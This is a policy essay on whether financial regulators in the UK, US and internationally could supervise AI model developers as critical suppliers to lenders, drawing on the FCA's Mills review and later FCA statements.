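Agents make this worse because small differences accumulate. If an agent takes 20 steps to process an application, and the replacement model has a 99% chance of taking each step as the old model would have, about 18% of applications will include at least one different step (1 − 0.99²⁰). Many of those differences will be harmless, and some will be improvements, but the lender has to find out which.

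An authority should therefore ask how long it would take a lender to get a replacement model running, and how long until the lender has checked that model's decisions. During a short outage, a lender could use an unchecked replacement if loan officers reviewed every case. Before switching permanently, it would need to do the full check, which could mean running several thousand old applications through both models and comparing the results. If most lenders can do this within two weeks, the provider is less critical than you would assume from its number of customers.

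On present evidence, a few of the largest developers could plausibly meet the EU's criteria soon, as officials suggested in Paris this month. The UK's test will be harder to meet until large banks depend on these models for payments or similar work.

### What resilience supervision would cover

The existing regimes would suit some of a developer's risks very well. A supervisor can ask a developer much the same questions it asks a cloud company: whether it has enough spare servers, who can get at customers' data, how it releases updates, and how quickly it can restore the previous version. The supervisor would also have to look at planned withdrawals, which can disrupt customers even when nothing has broken. If a developer retires a model with 60 days' notice and a lender needs 90 days to check the replacement, the lender goes a month without a model it has checked.

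A faulty update that makes answers worse is a borderline case. The supervisor could criticise a developer for sending the update to everybody at once, but would find it harder to act on the misread payslips, because the service would still be available, secure and easy to restore.

Biased decisions and unsuitable advice are even further from the regimes' purpose. A resilience supervisor has no particular knowledge of who deserves a loan or which pension suits a customer. Dangerous capabilities don't fit the regimes either. If a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, the bank may not be the developer's customer, and supervising the services the developer sells to banks would do little to stop the criminal.

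### A British review of AI in retail finance

The FCA's board asked one of its executive directors to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The resulting report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), drew on 140 written submissions, meetings and roundtables in the UK and abroad, consumer focus groups, and a survey. The FCA says more than 5,000 consumers took the survey in April.

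This evidence is stronger on what consumers and firms think than on how failures spread. The submissions described reliance on a core group of American models and a handful of cloud companies, but the review did not measure how often firms that share a model fail together. Kirk, Toms and colleagues caution in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, their summary for the law firm Skadden, that the review also offers little evidence on trading or other wholesale business.

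Mills concludes that the current rules are sound but that supervising firms one at a time will miss some of the risk. Reliance on the same suppliers exposes many firms to the same failure, automation spreads harm quickly between firms, and complex systems make the build-up of risk hard to see. "None of it is visible firm by firm", Mills warns. In one example, similar to the payslip case, lenders that use similar models could all withdraw from the same group of customers.

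The review proposes that the FCA use AI tools to look for patterns across firms, map shared dependencies and stress-test how systems behave together. It also proposes that the authorities agree in advance how they would respond to an AI failure that hits many firms, and rehearse that response. But elsewhere Mills writes that firm-level supervision and regular coordination between authorities can continue to manage AI risks to financial services. The two positions are compatible only if coordination goes beyond meetings and includes collecting comparable data from many firms.

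The Mills review would keep financial firms accountable for what their AI does, even when another company supplies the model. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, named executives must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules in their area. No firm asked to change this. The review expects the regime to work well while people make the decisions, but to be harder to apply when AI acts within set limits and people only monitor it, because an executive could then struggle to show what control anyone had.

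When firms share suppliers, Mills thinks a single firm's precautions may stop being enough once AI prepares actions for people to approve, as many loan assistants already do. If Mills is right, regulators will need better oversight of shared suppliers before they need to rethink who is accountable.

### Which powers would close which gaps

Mills recommends that the FCA review general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude within three to six months, so by 6 January 2027 at the latest. People already use these tools for decisions about savings, mortgages and debt. The FCA regulates activities, such as giving personal investment advice as a business, and a general chatbot can influence the same decisions without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. After the review, the FCA could amend its guidance, ask the government to change what it regulates, or leave things as they are.

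In the longer term, Mills suggests that the FCA consider asking the government for three sets of powers:

- stronger powers under the critical third parties regime, which the review notes is "currently restricted to systemic issues"
- direct powers under the Designated Activities Regime, through which the Treasury can bring a particular activity under FCA rules without making the company become a fully authorised financial firm
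- direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which at present belong to the Competition and Markets Authority.

The review includes no draft wording, so the reach of the stronger supplier powers is a matter of judgement. The most useful extension would probably cover failures that harm many customers without threatening the financial system, such as 400 lenders refusing people with two jobs. The FCA could then require a developer to give notice of model changes, release them gradually and report when the model's answers get worse.

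| Problem | Under the present supplier regimes | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Outage, security breach or slow recovery | Covered once the authority designates the developer | Designation |
| Update that makes answers worse | Release procedures covered, quality of answers probably not | Wider supplier powers, plus lenders' own tests |
| Wrong or biased loan decisions | Not covered | Deployer duties to test, review and hear appeals, with information from the provider |
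| Unsuitable advice from a bank's assistant | Not covered | The bank's existing duties to its customers |
| Unsuitable advice from a general chatbot | Not covered | A change to the activities the FCA regulates |
| Dangerous capabilities | Not covered | A general AI regulator |

Even where wider powers covered the developer, they would be a poor substitute for the lender's duties. The FCA could order a developer to test its model on payslips from two employers, but it couldn't sensibly order the developer to choose the right cut-off score for each of 400 lenders.

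Making a financial regulator responsible for dangerous capabilities would also be a mistake. The FCA has an interest in whether a model can attack banks, but a developer also has to prevent its models from helping with biological weapons, where the FCA has no expertise. The EU gives this job to its AI Office, but the UK has no equivalent regulator. Mills treats coordination between existing regulators as the way to manage without one.

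### How the FCA responded

The FCA says its chair, Ashley Alder, welcomed the review in July and said the recommendations built on work already under way. In October its chief data, information and intelligence officer, Jessica Rusu, announced that the regulator was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its existing work, as EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports.

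Rusu asked the providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice. In the April survey, only 40% of consumers knew that they would have no formal route to compensation after investment advice from such a tool. Disclaimers could correct that misunderstanding, but they would not give consumers any protection, and the FCA set no deadline for adding them.

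Her remarks on incidents are more relevant to shared suppliers. She thought major incident reports should include significant AI failures and near misses. If each report also had to name the underlying model, the FCA could trace shared faults without any new power over the developer. The good-practice examples the FCA published at the same time create no new requirements, and firms remain responsible for AI that third parties supply.

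The longer-term request for powers looks less likely to make progress soon. Three days after Rusu's speech, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, stressed that the regulator would not advocate changes to AI law despite the risks, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Stronger powers over critical suppliers would almost certainly need legislation. Ministers could act without the FCA's encouragement, since they were already considering a power of their own to inspect AI companies.

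In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy AI agents in finance. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that some of these products may need authorisation at launch, and that others may come to need it as they develop. The FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. It also reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

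The FCA can also regulate an AI developer through authorisation. A developer that sold the public an agent to arrange loans might have to become an authorised firm and follow conduct rules for that product, including rules on how it treats customers. Critical-supplier supervision wouldn't impose those rules. But authorisation wouldn't help the 400 lenders if the developer only supplied the model behind their assistants.

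### Supervising banks' suppliers in the United States

American regulators have had direct access to banks' suppliers for decades. Under the Bank Service Company Act, which dates from 1962, when a bank hires another company to do certain work, the bank's federal regulator may regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first.

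The Act requires no designation, so regulators can examine a supplier as soon as it starts doing the work, without first showing that its failure could threaten the whole financial system. That would avoid much of the delay seen in the UK. The regulators can also share their examination reports with the supplier's client banks, which gives small banks findings they couldn't have obtained alone.

The Act also has gaps. It covers work such as processing cheques and preparing statements, along with other "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Summarising a loan file probably qualifies, but it is less clear that an agent deciding on the loan does. The Act applies to work that a bank has someone do for it, so a developer two contracts away from the bank could dispute whether it is doing any. The regulator of credit unions, which are member-owned lenders, has had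 no equivalent power since Congress let a temporary one expire at the end of 2001. If the 400 lenders were American and half of them were credit unions, examiners might be able to inspect the software firm on behalf of only 200.

A power to examine is also less useful if examiners don't know what to expect of a supplier. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. One argument for waiting is that detailed guidance on agents could be out of date within months. The Act still applies and banks must still manage their suppliers, but without guidance, banks and examiners have no common standard for judging an agent, and two examiners could reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

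In September, state attorneys general warned Congress about AI's threat to the financial system. Pape says they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies. Attorneys general enforce consumer law in their own states, usually after a complaint, so they have reason to want federal supervisors to deal with a shared fault earlier. Congress could help by stating that the Act covers AI models, including those that reach a bank through another supplier, and by restoring the credit union regulator's power.

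### International standards

A large developer sells the same model in dozens of countries, and financial firms would like those countries to impose similar requirements. At the roundtables, several participants urged the Bank of England to use its seats on international bodies to bring national rules closer together.

One of those bodies, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. In June 2026 it published a consultation report on sound practices for responsible AI adoption. Mills describes this report and a toolkit from the international body for securities regulators as early resources, since neither body is yet trying to set comprehensive standards.

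The FSB can't compel an AI developer to do anything. Its practices reach suppliers indirectly, when national authorities adopt them or banks put them into contracts. Its 2023 toolkit on third-party risk already encourages authorities to identify suppliers on which many financial firms depend and to work together across borders. For AI, the most valuable addition would be a common way to record the developer, model and version behind each important system. Supervisors in Poland and Ireland could then discover that they were investigating the same fault.

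### How direct supervision could go wrong

Once an authority inspects the developer, lenders may relax their own checks. A supervisor could detect this by sending the same 20 test applications, each with a known payslip error, through a sample of lenders every year. If the lenders' staff caught 17 of the errors before the developer was designated and only 10 a year later, they would probably have become too trusting. People usually reply that every lender keeps its legal duties, as the FCA has repeated twice this autumn, but that answers the concern only if supervisors keep testing lenders. Supervisors may be tempted to move the staff who run those tests to the team that inspects the developer.

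That team might not have enough people who understand the technology. One sign would be inspection findings that concern only committees, policies and missing documents, or that repeat the developer's test results without the supervisor running any experiments. Mills recommends that the FCA build the ability to assess models itself, based in its existing AI Lab, so that it doesn't have to rely on what firms and providers tell it. The review also recommends a closer relationship with the government's AI Security Institute. Both would help, but neither would increase the total number of experts.

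The shortage would matter less if supervisors kept to outages, security and recovery, because staff who can examine a cloud company already have many of the skills for that work. Powers over the quality of a model's answers would make the shortage more serious, so if Parliament grants them, supervisors should hire new staff beforehand, or at least at the same time.

Supervision could also strengthen the largest developers. If compliance cost £5 million a year, it would take 0.05% of revenue from a developer that earns £10 billion and 5% from one that earns £100 million. But the authorities would designate the larger company first, so the cost might help its smaller competitors. The bigger danger is that lenders come to treat designation as a mark of quality. Tenders that accept only designated developers would be a clear sign of this, as would requests for designation from small developers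 just trying to stay in the market.

The UK already forbids suppliers from presenting designation as an endorsement. An authority could go further and publish the tests and contract terms it expects of designated developers, so that a smaller company could adopt them voluntarily and show lenders the results. A famous name would still be an advantage, but lenders would also have test results to compare.

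Finally, a financial regime does not cover other sectors. A hospital may write discharge letters with the same model the 400 lenders use. Under such a regime, the developer could warn its banking customers about a faulty update on Monday, while the hospital learns of it from the news on Thursday. The developer could also build spare capacity for banks alone.

Hospitals will often benefit from financial supervision of AI developers, because a developer that repairs a shared model usually repairs it for everyone. Financial supervisors can also pass warnings to other regulators where the law allows. But they can't set priorities for hospitals, and in a severe shortage of computing capacity they would have good reason to put banks first. A regulator responsible for both sectors should decide between them. Until the UK has one, a hospital could ask for a contract that entitles it to any safety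 warning the developer gives to banks.
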